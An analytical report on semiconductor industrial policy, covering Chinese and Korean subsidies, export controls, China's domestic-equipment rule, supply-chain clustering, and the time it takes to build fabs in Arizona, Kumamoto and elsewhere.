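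China gave its shipbuilders an estimated $91 billion between 2006 and 2013, according to an extract on the financial site FastBull. Of this, 69% helped new yards to enter, for example through cheap land, 25% supported production and 6% investment. The subsidies raised investment by 140%. According to another extract, on the blog gulzar05 (2025), 143 firms entered with the subsidies, compared with 64 in a simulation without them.

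More than half of the new yards, then, would not have existed without the policy. But the returns were low, the industry split into many small firms, and yards stood idle. The extra ships also pushed down world prices, so part of the benefit went to foreign shipping companies. An earlier version of the paper, *China's Industrial Policy*, concluded that production and investment subsidies could be justified if a country wanted market share, but that entry subsidies were wasteful. China could have avoided much of the waste by spending more in slumps and backing more productive yards. Officials later drew up a "white list" of yards to support, but it left out the most efficient ones, according to a column by the same economists.

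Mature logic and power chips are probably the closest parallel to shipbuilding, since many Chinese provinces have tried to start a producer. Memory goes through the same booms and gluts, so the advice to spend in slumps applies there too, and Hefei in effect kept CXMT going through a slump. Entry subsidies might be even more wasteful in leading-edge logic than they were for ships, because very few firms can enter at all and one large foundry learns faster than ten small ones.

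### South Korea after 1979

South Korea's heavy-industry drive is a better test of whether industries survive after state support ends, because the support ended suddenly. In 1973 President Park Chung-hee, worried that the United States was withdrawing its troops, began steering cheap credit and tax breaks to steel, other metals, ships, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Park's assassination in 1979 ended the drive.

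Nathan Lane's 2025 study *Manufacturing Revolutions* compares the favoured industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing before, during and after the drive. The favoured industries grew faster during the drive and kept their gains after the government withdrew its support. Several became strong exporters years later, and industries that bought their products also benefited. A security scare set the timing of the drive, rather than a boom in steel or electronics, which makes it harder to argue that the government simply backed industries that were about to take off.

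The comparison may still overstate the drive's effect. Credit that went to shipyards did not go to textile mills, so some of the gap could come from the mills doing worse. Survival also does not show that the drive was worth what it cost.

Korean firms could also license foreign technology, buy foreign machines and sell to the United States, advantages that Chinese chipmakers now lack. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. The drive included electronics, but Samsung's big push into DRAM came only in 1983. Lane's results show that temporary support can have lasting effects in a country open to foreign know-how, but they do not show whether it can in a country that is partly cut off, as China is.

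### China's survivors and failures

Supporters of Chinese policy cite SMIC more than any other surviving firm, and it depends less on grants than it used to. But the state still owns large stakes in it, and it gains customers from both American export controls and Chinese pressure on buyers, so it has not yet shown that it could do without the state.

YMTC, which makes flash memory, started in Wuhan in 2016 with money from the Big Fund, local funds and Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group that Tsinghua University controlled. It became a serious competitor to Samsung in a few years and kept producing after the United States restricted its supplies in 2022.

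HSMC, or Wuhan Hongxin, started in the same city a year later. It announced plans to invest about 128 billion yuan and hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC. But its founders had no record in chipmaking, and the private money they had promised didn't arrive. The company used its ASML lithography machine as collateral for a bank loan. The district government took over in late 2020 and sent the remaining staff home a few months later.

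Tsinghua Unigroup borrowed heavily to buy companies, defaulted on its bonds in November 2020 and entered a court-supervised restructuring in 2021. A group of state-backed investors took it over in 2022. Unigroup is hard to classify because its creditors lost money, but YMTC, which it had helped to launch, kept making memory throughout and is one of China's best chipmakers. Capacity can survive insolvency if a new owner takes over a working fab, but HSMC did not have one.

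Investigators detained the Big Fund's head, Ding Wenwu, in the corruption cases surrounding the fund. Corruption on that scale makes it more likely that money went to the wrong companies, but it doesn't prove it, because a manager can also take a bribe from a good company.

### Judging a portfolio by its winners

Supporters of state investment reply that failures like HSMC are to be expected. They argue that venture capitalists lose money on most of their companies and make their profits from a few, so critics shouldn't judge a state portfolio by its worst investments.

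One large success can justify many failed investments, but checking whether it does requires adding up all of them. Suppose a state puts 10 billion yuan into each of ten chipmakers. Nine fail completely, and after ten years its stake in the tenth is worth 150 billion. That is a fifteenfold gain on the winner, but the whole portfolio has grown only from 100 billion to 150 billion, or about 4% a year. If the state could have earned 4% on safe bonds, it took large risks for no extra return, unless the surviving company also brings security or know-how that its share price doesn't reflect.

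The net return on China's state investments is hard to calculate because different parties made the gains and bore the losses. The Big Fund reported a large gain on its first phase, but HSMC's losses fell mainly on a Wuhan district, lenders and unpaid contractors. A fair accounting would also have to include the losses of local governments that tried to copy Hefei and failed, and nobody has published one.

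A good return would not establish additionality either. If private investors would have funded the successful company anyway, the state made a profit but added no capacity. A state can also lose money on a fab that the country badly needed and that no one else would have built. There is at least some evidence of additionality for CXMT, since private investors turned it down in 2016.

Venture investors also stop funding companies that miss their targets. If a state keeps funding such companies, its gains and losses won't balance as they do in venture capital, however good its winners are. Stopping is harder for local officials who have promised a city a chip plant, and for ministers who have said that a project must not fail, as Japan's has about Rapidus. The district government did shut HSMC down, though, within about four years of the company's founding.

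### Export controls as a rival explanation

Chinese subsidies struggled to make Chinese fabs want Chinese machines. But once export controls by the United States and its allies restricted sales of foreign machines, fabs had to look for domestic suppliers regardless of the subsidies. The later rise in the localisation rate therefore doesn't prove that the subsidies worked.

Controls also raise costs by cutting firms off from foreign know-how. In the earlier example, a foundry that had never been able to learn from abroad would have experience of 100,000 wafers instead of 238,000, and its wafers would cost 37% more. It would gain more from further production, since doubling its output would cut its costs by 22%, compared with 12% for the foundry that could learn from abroad. But its costs would still be higher than the other foundry's were at the start.

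Miao simulated both effects for a related policy, the CHIPS Act's limits on what recipients can build in China. In the model, leading foreign foundries can't build there, and less technology leaks to Chinese firms. Leaks matter a lot because firms that lag behind pay only 22% of the leader's unit cost of research. But if trade breaks down, Chinese foundries have the home market to themselves, and Miao estimates that market at 22% of world demand for advanced chips. The policy can therefore slow Chinese firms down or help them catch up, depending on how well the restrictions stop leaks and how likely a breakdown is. The simulation doesn't measure how much of China's actual progress came from controls.

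Comparing types of machine might separate the effect of subsidies from that of export controls. In an invented example, the Chinese-made share rises by 20 percentage points for machines under export controls and by 12 points for machines that fabs can still import. If subsidies helped both types equally, the controls would account for the 8-point difference. But the Big Fund's third phase deliberately moved towards equipment that China can no longer import, so subsidies did not help both types equally. No published study seems to have solved this problem for chipmaking equipment.

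It may be impossible to separate the effects of the subsidies from those of the export controls. A toolmaker that depended on state money until 2022 and then won its first large orders because of the controls needed both. Without the subsidies it would have closed before the orders came, and without the controls the orders might never have come. All of its sales could therefore be attributed to either policy. For such companies, the controls have also replaced some of the support that the survival test is supposed to remove. The test will come if the United States and its allies ever let Chinese fabs buy foreign tools freely again, and the fabs have to choose between those and the domestic tools they now use.

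## What makes a supply chain deep and dense

Chinese fabs would freely choose Chinese machines only if those machines were good enough. A toolmaker improves its machines by working with customers, which is easier when many of them are nearby. A government can fund a fab by passing a single law, but the companies that repair the fab's pumps, purify its acids and redesign its worn parts will set up nearby only if they expect enough work.

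### How proximity works

The economist Alfred Marshall gave the standard explanation of industrial clusters in *Principles of Economics* (1890). Firms in the same trade settle near one another because they can share skilled workers and specialist suppliers and pick up one another's ideas.

In chipmaking, one benefit of a dense supply chain is faster repairs. Suppose a fab makes 1,000 wafers a day, and one of the ten machines that limit its output breaks down, so it loses 100 wafers a day. If each wafer is worth $15,000, waiting three days for a part from another continent costs $4.5 million, while a supplier in the next town might deliver it that afternoon. The fab can keep spare parts, but not for every possible fault.

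Trials of new parts also go faster. Suppose a cooling plate needs eight versions before it works, and the customer takes three days to test each one. The trials take 32 days if each delivery takes a day, and 80 if each takes a week. The 48-day difference matters a great deal to a chip designer that releases a new generation every year.

Engineers can also change jobs without moving house. Someone who has learned to tune etching machines at one fab can take that experience to another fab, or to the company that makes the machines. Having several possible employers nearby makes engineers more willing to specialise.

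A specialist supplier needs enough local customers to survive. Suppose a repair workshop costs $6 million a year to run and earns $1.5 million a year from each fab. A region with three fabs cannot support a workshop, so all three send their parts elsewhere for repair. A region with eight fabs can support two competing workshops. This makes clusters hard to start and hard to dislodge once they exist.

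*Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti, 2010) compared American counties that won a big new plant with the runners-up for the same plant. Five years after the opening, existing factories in the winning counties were 12% more productive than those in the losing ones, and the gain was larger for factories whose workers and technology were similar to the new plant's. This is good evidence that a large plant can help its neighbours, but weaker evidence on whether new suppliers will move to a place that has few of them.

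### Taiwan and southern China

A chip can go from wafer to server without leaving Taiwan. Nvidia's *How the World’s Most Advanced AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Invents the Future* (2026) names nine of the company's main manufacturing partners, and six are Taiwanese. TSMC makes the chips, SPIL packages them, KYEC tests them, Unimicron makes substrates and circuit boards, and Foxconn and Wistron build servers. TSMC has worked with Nvidia since 1998, and SPIL and KYEC have done so for more than twenty years.

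Nvidia's operations chief, Deb Shoquist, describes a Taiwanese supplier who phones at 3 a.m. with a fix for the latest problem. If she was in California, it was early evening in Taiwan, so the story mostly shows how much a committed supplier can do from across an ocean, though distance matters more when someone has to carry a part to a machine.

Southern China's cluster grew up around phones, computers and other electronics, so makers of connectors, copper laminates and drilling tools have far more factories to sell to than any single product would support. Victory Giant, which makes circuit boards for Nvidia, is in Huizhou, Guangdong province, according to I-Connect007's *Nvidia’s PCB Vendor Victory Giant Plans to Raise Funds* (2025). The company's shares rose nearly 600% in the first ten months of 2025, and Bloomberg's *Victory Giant Tops Asia Stocks as Nvidia Link Fuels 600% Surge* (2025)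 attributes part of its appeal to how quickly it can meet customers' needs.

China's chip industry is less compact than Taiwan's. Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen are the main centres for logic chips, and Wuhan and Hefei for memory, according to Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026). Beijing and Shenzhen are nearly 2,000 kilometres apart. Competition between provinces has helped to spread the industry across several clusters, which leaves fewer fabs within reach of any one workshop.

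### The 50% rule

China has tried to guarantee customers for its toolmakers by making fabs buy from them. *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (Reuters, December 2025) described a rule that the government has never published. Chipmakers that want state approval to build or expand a fab must show, through their procurement tenders, that at least half the equipment will be Chinese. Three people familiar with the rule told Reuters that officials usually reject applications that fall short.

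Officials make exceptions when supplies are tight, and they relax the requirement for advanced production lines because Chinese companies do not yet make all the machines those lines need. In other cases, they want much more than half of the machines to be Chinese-made, and eventually all of them. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Ramps Up Chip Tool Push, Sets 70% Target by 2027* (2026) cites a Japanese report that the government wants fabs using mature processes to reach 70% by 2027.

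The rule does more than respond to export controls, since it also steers fabs away from American, Japanese, South Korean and European machines they can still buy. A former Naura employee told Reuters that fabs such as SMIC used to prefer American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance".

#### What suppliers learn from guaranteed orders

A toolmaker can test an etching machine in its own laboratory, but only a working fab will run thousands of wafers through it and then through hundreds of later steps. The fab's engineers trace failed wafers to a gas flow, a temperature or a worn part, and the toolmaker changes the machine and tries again. Without orders from fabs, the toolmaker never gets this information, however much the state spends on its research.

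Naura's etching machines recently came into use in 14-nanometre production, and the company is now testing them on SMIC's 7-nanometre line. One of Reuters' sources said the 50% rule had sped up this work. Naura has also made replacement wafer-holding chucks for machines from Lam Research, an American company that could no longer service them after the 2023 export controls. Suppliers can learn from such repairs how a competitor's machines wear out.

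Hwatsing, which makes machines that polish wafers flat, shows how long the process can take. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the company's technology to work that began at Tsinghua University in 2000. The city of Tianjin and an investment arm of the university founded the company in 2013. China's share of the world market for these machines rose from only 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023. Hwatsing says that SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC and CXMT use its machines and that this helps its research.

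Chinese fabs often approve domestic machines within about a year, faster than they approve foreign ones, according to the Japanese report. The reason could be closer cooperation or a lower standard, since a fab that must buy Chinese machines has less reason to be strict. Sales to customers outside China are a better test, since a company like TSMC has no obligation to buy Chinese machines. AMEC, Naura's smaller rival, has an etching machine in validation on TSMC's advanced lines, according to TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026).

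#### What weaker machines cost the fab

A fab produces less when its machines are less reliable. It needs nine machines that run 80% of the time to match the output of eight that run 90% of the time, plus the cleanroom space for the extra machine.

A machine that leaves more defects also lowers the yield, and the loss is much greater for large chips. In the simple yield model from earlier, if weaker machines raise the defect density from 0.1 to 0.15 per square centimetre, the yield of a 1 square centimetre chip falls from 90% to 86%, and the fab loses about 5% of its good chips. For an accelerator die of 8 square centimetres, the yield falls from 45% to 30%, a loss of a third. Relaxing the rule for advanced lines therefore makes sense even where a Chinese machine exists.

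The 50% rule in effect makes chipmakers subsidise toolmakers, though there seems to be no public figure for how much Chinese fabs lose this way.

### Why one count gives 35% and another 23%

The localisation rate is the share of an input that buyers get from domestic makers. The China Semiconductor Industry Association put the rate for chipmaking equipment at 35% in 2025, up from 25% in 2024 and above the official target of 30%. Yole Group, a French market-research firm, put it at 23.2% in 2025, up from 8% in 2021.

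Yole seems to measure Chinese companies' share of spending on equipment in China. Its *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) puts that market at $30 billion in 2021 and $46.7 billion in 2025. On those figures, Chinese toolmakers' sales rose from $2.4 billion to $10.8 billion. Foreign toolmakers' sales also rose, from $27.6 billion to about $36 billion, even though their share of the market fell from 92% to about 77%.

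The association's figure is harder to interpret. TrendForce and van Gerven (2026), in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, both describe it as the domestic share of the equipment that Chinese chipmakers use, but neither explains whether the association counts machines or money. If, for example, a fab buys 35 Chinese machines at $2 million each and 65 foreign ones at $4 million each, Chinese toolmakers supply 35% of the machines but receive only 21% of the money.

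A broader definition of equipment could also raise the rate. Deloitte China also puts the rate at 35%, for a market of $55.9 billion, according to Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026). That market is $9.2 billion larger than Yole's, perhaps because it includes more of the machines that test and package chips. But for the broader definition alone to explain the gap, Chinese companies would have to make about 95% of the extra equipment, which is very unlikely.

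Company accounts fit Yole's 23% better than Deloitte's 35%. Thirty-five per cent of $55.9 billion is $19.6 billion. Naura and AMEC, two of China's largest toolmakers, had combined revenue of 21 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, or roughly $6 billion a year. The other Chinese toolmakers would together have had to sell more than twice as much as these two for the total to reach $19.6 billion. So 23% is probably closer to the true share of spending, though 35% may be right as a share of the number of machines.

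Neither number shows whether the 50% rule is working, because both include advanced lines, replacement machines and orders from before the rule. A country can also make good chips without a high localisation rate. South Korea's rate is about 20%, according to Financial News, and its companies lead the world in HBM. The rate matters much more to a country that might lose access to foreign machines.

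### From polishing to lithography

China's dependence varies greatly from one kind of machine to another.

| Type of machine | Chinese share of China's market, 2025 (Yole) | Chinese association's rate, 2025 | Chinese share of world market, 2024 (CSET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing and thinning | Over 30% | No figure | Almost 11% for polishing in 2023 |
| Etching and cleaning | Over 30% | Over 40% for etching | Almost 9% |
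| Deposition | Over 30% | Over 40% | 7% |
| Ion implantation | About 12% | No figure | No figure |
| Measurement and inspection | About 12% | 25% | No figure |
| Lithography | Under 5% | 18% | Negligible |

CSET's shares look low because they are shares of the world market. Worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment were $135.1 billion in 2025, according to SEMI (2026), so China buys roughly 40% of the total by Deloitte's count. If Chinese etching companies sell almost entirely at home, their 9% of the world market is about 22% of the Chinese market.

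Chinese companies have gained most in etching, deposition and polishing, where a fab needs many machines and can try a new one on a less demanding step. Naura supplies more than 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines, according to TrendForce. Piotech raised its share of one type of deposition machine at YMTC from 15% to 30%. By 2025 three Chinese toolmakers were among the world's 20 largest by sales, up from one in 2022, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026).

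Averages for each category hide weak spots. In atomic layer deposition, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time and which the most advanced chips require, Chinese companies had less than 1% of the world market in 2024. In machines for stripping off the light-sensitive coating, they tied with Japanese companies at 35%, but worldwide sales of those machines came to only $300 million, compared with $18.5 billion for dry etching. The largest Chinese-owned supplier of stripping machines is Mattson, an American company that a Beijing state investor bought in 2016, so the Chinese share of that market doesn't necessarily reflect local learning.

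Measurement and inspection machines are a less well-known weakness than lithography. Engineers use the defects these machines find to work out which other machine to fix, so a fab without good measurement and inspection will improve everything else more slowly.

Lithography remains the largest gap. ASML and Japanese companies supply nearly the whole world market, and China's SMEE has only 4% of sales of one older type of machine. The association's 18% probably includes cheaper machines, such as those for packaging. Yole Group finds that Chinese lithography companies specialise in these. State-affiliated buyers placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, but these were worth only 850 million yuan. The average order was about 2 million yuan (less than $300,000), far too little to buy a modern lithography machine.

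SMEE's machine for 28-nanometre chips is in verification, according to TrendForce. Chinese scientists have assembled a prototype EUV machine, partly from components of old ASML systems. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Yole expects the overall localisation rate for equipment to reach only 39% by 2030, in which case Chinese fabs would still spend most of their equipment money abroad if foreign governments allowed the sales.

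### Chinese parts in Nvidia's servers

The West also depends on China for server parts. American export controls mainly cover accelerators, memory and the machines that make them, but a server needs many other parts, and Chinese factories make a large share of these.

Nearly all circuit boards for AI servers, including Nvidia's, come from factories in China, according to *Hidden beneath AI chips, Chinese-made circuit boards raise national security concerns*, a CNBC report republished by EMSNow. A trade association that campaigns for subsidies estimates that the American share of world production of all circuit boards has fallen from about 30% to 4%.

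But not every factory in China belongs to a Chinese company. TTM, an American board maker, has its biggest plant there, and nearly three-quarters of that plant's boards go into data centres. Taiwanese companies also make boards on the mainland, and they are still better at the difficult ones. Mainland companies' yields on the most complex boards, those with 14 or more layers, are 10 to 15 percentage points lower than Taiwanese companies', according to City News Service's *China Circuit Board Makers at the Chokepoint of the AI Race*. The United States therefore depends more on China as a place to make boards than on Chinese know-how.

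Optical links are a clearer case of dependence on Chinese companies. An optical transceiver turns electrical signals into light and back, so that thousands of accelerators can exchange data through glass fibre. Chinese companies sell about two-thirds of the world's data-centre transceivers and take about 60% of the revenue, according to Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026). Innolight alone takes about 27% of the revenue, and the American company Coherent takes about 17%. Cignal AI (2026) puts Innolight's 2025 sales at more than $5 billion.

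American and Japanese companies once had a much larger share of the optical transceiver market, but most had left it by 2020, according to Lightwave's *LightCounting reports leadership shakeups in optical transceiver market* (2023). In August 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission was reportedly drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models. Counterpoint Research thinks that Western suppliers could not replace the volume China supplies within 12 to 24 months, and that a missing batch of transceivers can leave billions of dollars' worth of GPUs idle.

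The Chinese companies would suffer too. They buy their signal-processing chips from Broadcom and Marvell, and many of their lasers from Lumentum, Coherent and Mitsubishi Electric. More than 90% of their revenue from the fastest modules comes from customers outside China. Innolight and Eoptolink, its main Chinese rival, now do much of their final assembly for American customers in Thailand. That helps with tariffs but may do little for security. Boullenois and colleagues found that Chinese companies across many industries usually keep buying components from China when they build plants abroad.

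The available figures on power equipment cover whole data centres and the electricity grid more than servers. The United States imported more than 8,000 high-power transformers from China in the first ten months of 2025, compared with fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022, according to Techstrong IT. China also supplies over 40% of American battery imports and close to 30% of imports in some categories of transformers and switchgear. Taiwanese companies such as Delta Electronics and Asia Vital Components make much of the power and cooling hardware inside servers. They have factories in several Asian countries, including China, and there seems to be no public breakdown of their output by country.

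An Nvidia server therefore contains little Chinese technology that nobody else could supply, but replacing the Chinese boards and transceivers would take years. Subsidies for fabs don't reduce this dependence. Two bills before Congress would address part of it, one with a 25% tax credit for companies that buy American circuit boards and the other with $3 billion in grants for board makers. The tax credit is more like China's equipment rule than the CHIPS Act, since it increases demand for suppliers' products instead of funding factories. But it subsidizes the buyers, whereas China's rule mostly leaves them to bear the cost.

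### Whether suppliers follow fabs to Arizona and Texas

Some suppliers have followed TSMC to Arizona. The gas company Linde agreed in 2021 to spend about $600 million on plants to supply TSMC's site in Phoenix, a year before Congress passed the CHIPS Act. Gas suppliers are the most likely to follow a fab, because it uses huge volumes of gas that are hard to ship across an ocean.

Makers of other chemicals have been more cautious. In March 2024 Nikkei Asia reported that several suppliers to TSMC and Intel, including the Taiwanese companies LCY Chemical and Chang Chun, had delayed or scaled back plants in Arizona because of high building costs and a shortage of workers. TSMC had delayed its first Arizona fab the year before, and a chemical maker can ship from Taiwan while it waits.

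Packaging is following more slowly. When Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona in October 2025, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. Amkor, an American packaging company, began building a $7 billion site near Phoenix that month and planned to start production in early 2028. Amkor has its own CHIPS Act grant, so its plant is evidence of the effect of packaging subsidies as well as the fab's ability to attract suppliers.

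#### Server assembly in Texas

Texas has attracted server assembly much faster. Wistron opened a 324,000-square-foot plant in Fort Worth on July 21, 2026 (Chen 2026, *Why Wistron opened a factory in Texas*), and Foxconn has a plant in Houston. Eight Taiwanese electronics manufacturers have disclosed about $2.9 billion of factory purchases and investment plans in Texas since January 2024 (Wang 2026, *Taiwan tech firms' Texas factory commitments total US$2.9 billion*). That is nearly half of their US commitments, which must therefore total about $6 billion, compared with the $165 billion that TSMC alone plans to invest.

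American customers and the threat of tariffs are more likely reasons for these plants than subsidised fabs. Server assemblers do not qualify for the chip tax credit, and TSMC's fabs in Phoenix are more than 1,300 kilometres from Fort Worth. Assembly is also the easiest stage to move, since an assembler can import nearly every part. A server plant in Texas adds depth to American production, but it adds density only if makers of boards, cables and cooling parts set up nearby.

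#### Taiwan's $4 billion park

Taiwan's government wants to bring those smaller companies to the United States together. It plans several industrial parks there, starting in Texas, costing $2 billion to $4 billion each, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan planning US industrial parks with private funding, government aid* (2026). An industry association is raising at least $4 billion for the Texas park, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan raising $4 billion to build industrial park in Texas*. Private companies would provide the money, and the government would offer loan guarantees and help with visas and land.

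The park would directly address the coordination problem. A small maker of metal brackets or cable connectors cannot negotiate with Texas officials or build its own access road, and will not set up across the Pacific to serve one customer. In a park it can share these costs and have several customers from the start. The $4 billion would exceed the total that the eight larger manufacturers have disclosed for Texas so far.

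The association expects to finish planning parks in Texas and Arizona by the end of 2026 and only then to start recruiting companies, according to Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan firms keen on investing in US manufacturing*. Small suppliers may decide that Mexico is cheaper, and the association is considering a park there too. Roads, water and power could be another obstacle. Crane (2026), in *Moving the Texas Semiconductor Ecosystem to the Next Level*, argues that the growth of Texas's chip industry depends on turning current investment into better infrastructure, among other things.

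#### Stages that remain in Asia

| Stage | Where most production takes place | American position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic for accelerators | Taiwan | TSMC makes some in Arizona |
| HBM | South Korea, with some in Taiwan and Japan | SK hynix is building a plant in Indiana |
| CoWoS packaging | Taiwan | Amkor plans to start in 2028 |
| Packaging substrates | Taiwan and Japan | Very little production |
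| Circuit boards for AI servers | China | A few plants, which mainly serve defence |
| Optical transceivers | China and Thailand | Strong in lasers and signal chips, weaker in assembly |
| Server assembly | Asia and Mexico | New plants in Fort Worth and Houston |

An accelerator that TSMC makes in Phoenix may therefore go to Taiwan, where packagers join it to South Korean memory, and then to Texas, where Wistron mounts it in a server with Chinese-made boards. Amkor's plant could make the trip to Taiwan unnecessary, but the memory and substrates would still have to come from Asia.

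## How fast factories are built and output grows

TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025, but it does not expect volume production there until the third quarter of 2027. On December 4, 2026, it broke ground on a fifth fab in Phoenix without giving a production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Groundbreakings and finished buildings are therefore weak evidence of how many chips a country will soon have.

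A fab goes through four stages on the way to full output, and money shortens some of them much more than others.

| Stage | Main work | Can money shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to groundbreaking | Permits, land, finance, subsidy talks | Barely |
| Groundbreaking to finished building | Structure, cleanroom, power and water | Yes, with more crews and night shifts |
| Installing equipment to first chips | Connecting and testing the machines | Partly, if the machines and installers are available |
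| First chips to high yield and volume | Finding and fixing the causes of defects | Only by paying for wafers that fail |

Permits for a large American fab can take 12 to 18 months, according to *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. A subsidy can add to the wait. CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* warned in 2022 that CHIPS Act money could subject fabs to the environmental reviews that the law requires for federally funded projects. Congress later exempted some of the subsidised fabs.

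Extra money speeds up the construction of the building more than it does other stages of a fab project. A large fab costs more than $20 billion, including $4–6 billion for the building, according to figures from the engineering company Exyte in Semiconductor Digest. If night shifts added $1 billion to the cost and finished the building six months sooner, a fab selling 20,000 wafers a month at $15,000 each would bring in $1.8 billion of sales in those six months. A company with customers waiting might well pay for the night shifts itself, but one without customers would gain little from finishing the building early.

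Workers at a big fab then have to connect about 2,000 machines, each with around 50 links to power, gas, water and other supplies. Money helps a company order machines early, but TSMC could not use it to quickly get the skilled installers it lacked in Phoenix, and Chinese fabs cannot use it to buy EUV machines. Some Chinese companies have bought other equipment early. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected new American restrictions.

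Raising the yield takes repeated trials. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three months with similar processes, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. If engineers waited for finished chips before each change, SMIC could complete three rounds of trials in two years and TSMC eight. Engineers can inspect wafers partway through, so the real difference is smaller, but inspection is one of the areas where Chinese toolmakers are weakest.

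### Building times across countries

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) provides the best comparison for the years before the current subsidies. It found that 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan was fastest at 584 days, and the Americas took 736. The gap was wider in the last decade of the data.

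| | Average days, 2010–2020 | New fabs, 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 642 | 27 |
| China | 675 | 95 |
| United States | 918 | 22 |

The average time to build a fab in the United States had risen from 665 days in the 1990s. China's average had fallen from 747 days in the 2000s, even as it built more fabs. Over the three decades, China built 32 fabs able to process at least 100,000 wafers a month. The rest of the world built 24, none of them in the United States.

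These figures show that companies can build quickly in China, but they are weaker evidence about Chinese chipmakers because foreign firms such as Samsung and SK hynix owned most of the large advanced fabs there. The figures also leave out permits and the expansion of existing fabs.

Exyte's 2025 figures for building a fab, including permits and design, are 38 months in the United States, 34 in Europe and about 20 in Taiwan. The Taiwanese figure in Semiconductor Digest comes from one very large fab that an Exyte executive chose as an example, so the popular conclusion that American fabs take twice as long may come from comparing a typical American project with an especially fast Taiwanese one. In VerWey's averages for the 2010s, which exclude permits, American fabs took 43% longer than Taiwanese ones.

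Exyte blames American permits and the lack of round-the-clock construction, and credits Taiwanese builders' experience, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. The Taiwanese builders' drawings leave out about half the detail that Western builders need, because the crews already know what to do. A government may help local builders gain some of that experience by paying for several fabs in the same place, though it can't buy the experience directly.

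Recent Chinese fabs are hard to add to the comparison because their owners disclose so little. Huawei is adding two dedicated plants, but Tom's Hardware reports that even their ownership is unclear, and there seem to be no reliable public dates for the start and end of construction. Equipment purchases give a rough idea of the pace. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei's fab network spent almost nothing on wafer-making equipment in 2022 and $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. These figures don't show how many good chips the machines produce.

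### Arizona and Kumamoto

TSMC's own fabs allow a closer comparison, since the same company runs them.

| Fab | Chips | Start | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | 4-nanometre | Construction began in 2021 | Late 2024 |
| Arizona, second | 3-nanometre | TSMC announced it in December 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (target) |
| Arizona, third | 2-nanometre and denser | Groundbreaking in April 2025 | By the end of the decade (target) |
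| Kumamoto, first | Mature and mid-range | Construction began in 2022 | End of 2024 |
| Kumamoto, second | 3-nanometre | Construction under way by October 2025 | 2028 (target) |

The first fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto started volume production at about the same time, although TSMC had begun building in Arizona about a year earlier. The Arizona fab was the harder project because Kumamoto uses older processes. In 2023 TSMC postponed the Arizona start date to 2025, but the fab began volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). Its yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. TSMC's main difficulty in Arizona was equipping the fab, and it seems to have run the fab well once the machines were installed.

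Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC planned to bring the first machines into that fab in December 2022, so installation and the first production runs took about two years. TSMC has allowed less than a year for the same steps at the second fab. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported that equipment would start arriving in the fourth quarter of 2026. Installation was under way by TSMC's October earnings call, according to a transcript from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. If TSMC meets its target, it will have cut the time for these steps by more than half, partly because it now has trained staff next door.

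TSMC's third Arizona fab shows how slow construction can still be. TSMC broke ground at the end of April 2025 (Evertiq, *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab*, 2025). Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit* suggests that the permit was the last obstacle. The first machines are due in September 2027, 29 months after groundbreaking. In the 2010s, the average new fab in Taiwan went from groundbreaking to production in 21 months.

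In January 2026 TSMC responded to AI demand by moving the start of production at its second Arizona fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027. C. C. Wei said American customers had urged the company to hurry. TSMC had originally promised production in 2026, so the fab will still open about a year late.

In October 2026 TSMC also announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. The second Arizona fab will have taken at least 55 months. TSMC chose to delay the Arizona fab for part of that time, and it may have prepared the Tainan site before the announcement, but the gap is still large. TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) reports that TSMC historically stopped adding capacity to a process once it reached a target level, but AI customers have persuaded it to make an exception.

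TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown from $165 billion to $265 billion, which would pay for 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). President Trump put the figure at $365 billion at the December groundbreaking, but TSMC told Reuters that the plan had not changed. The tax credit may have influenced the date of the ceremony, since a fab must begin construction by December 31 to qualify.

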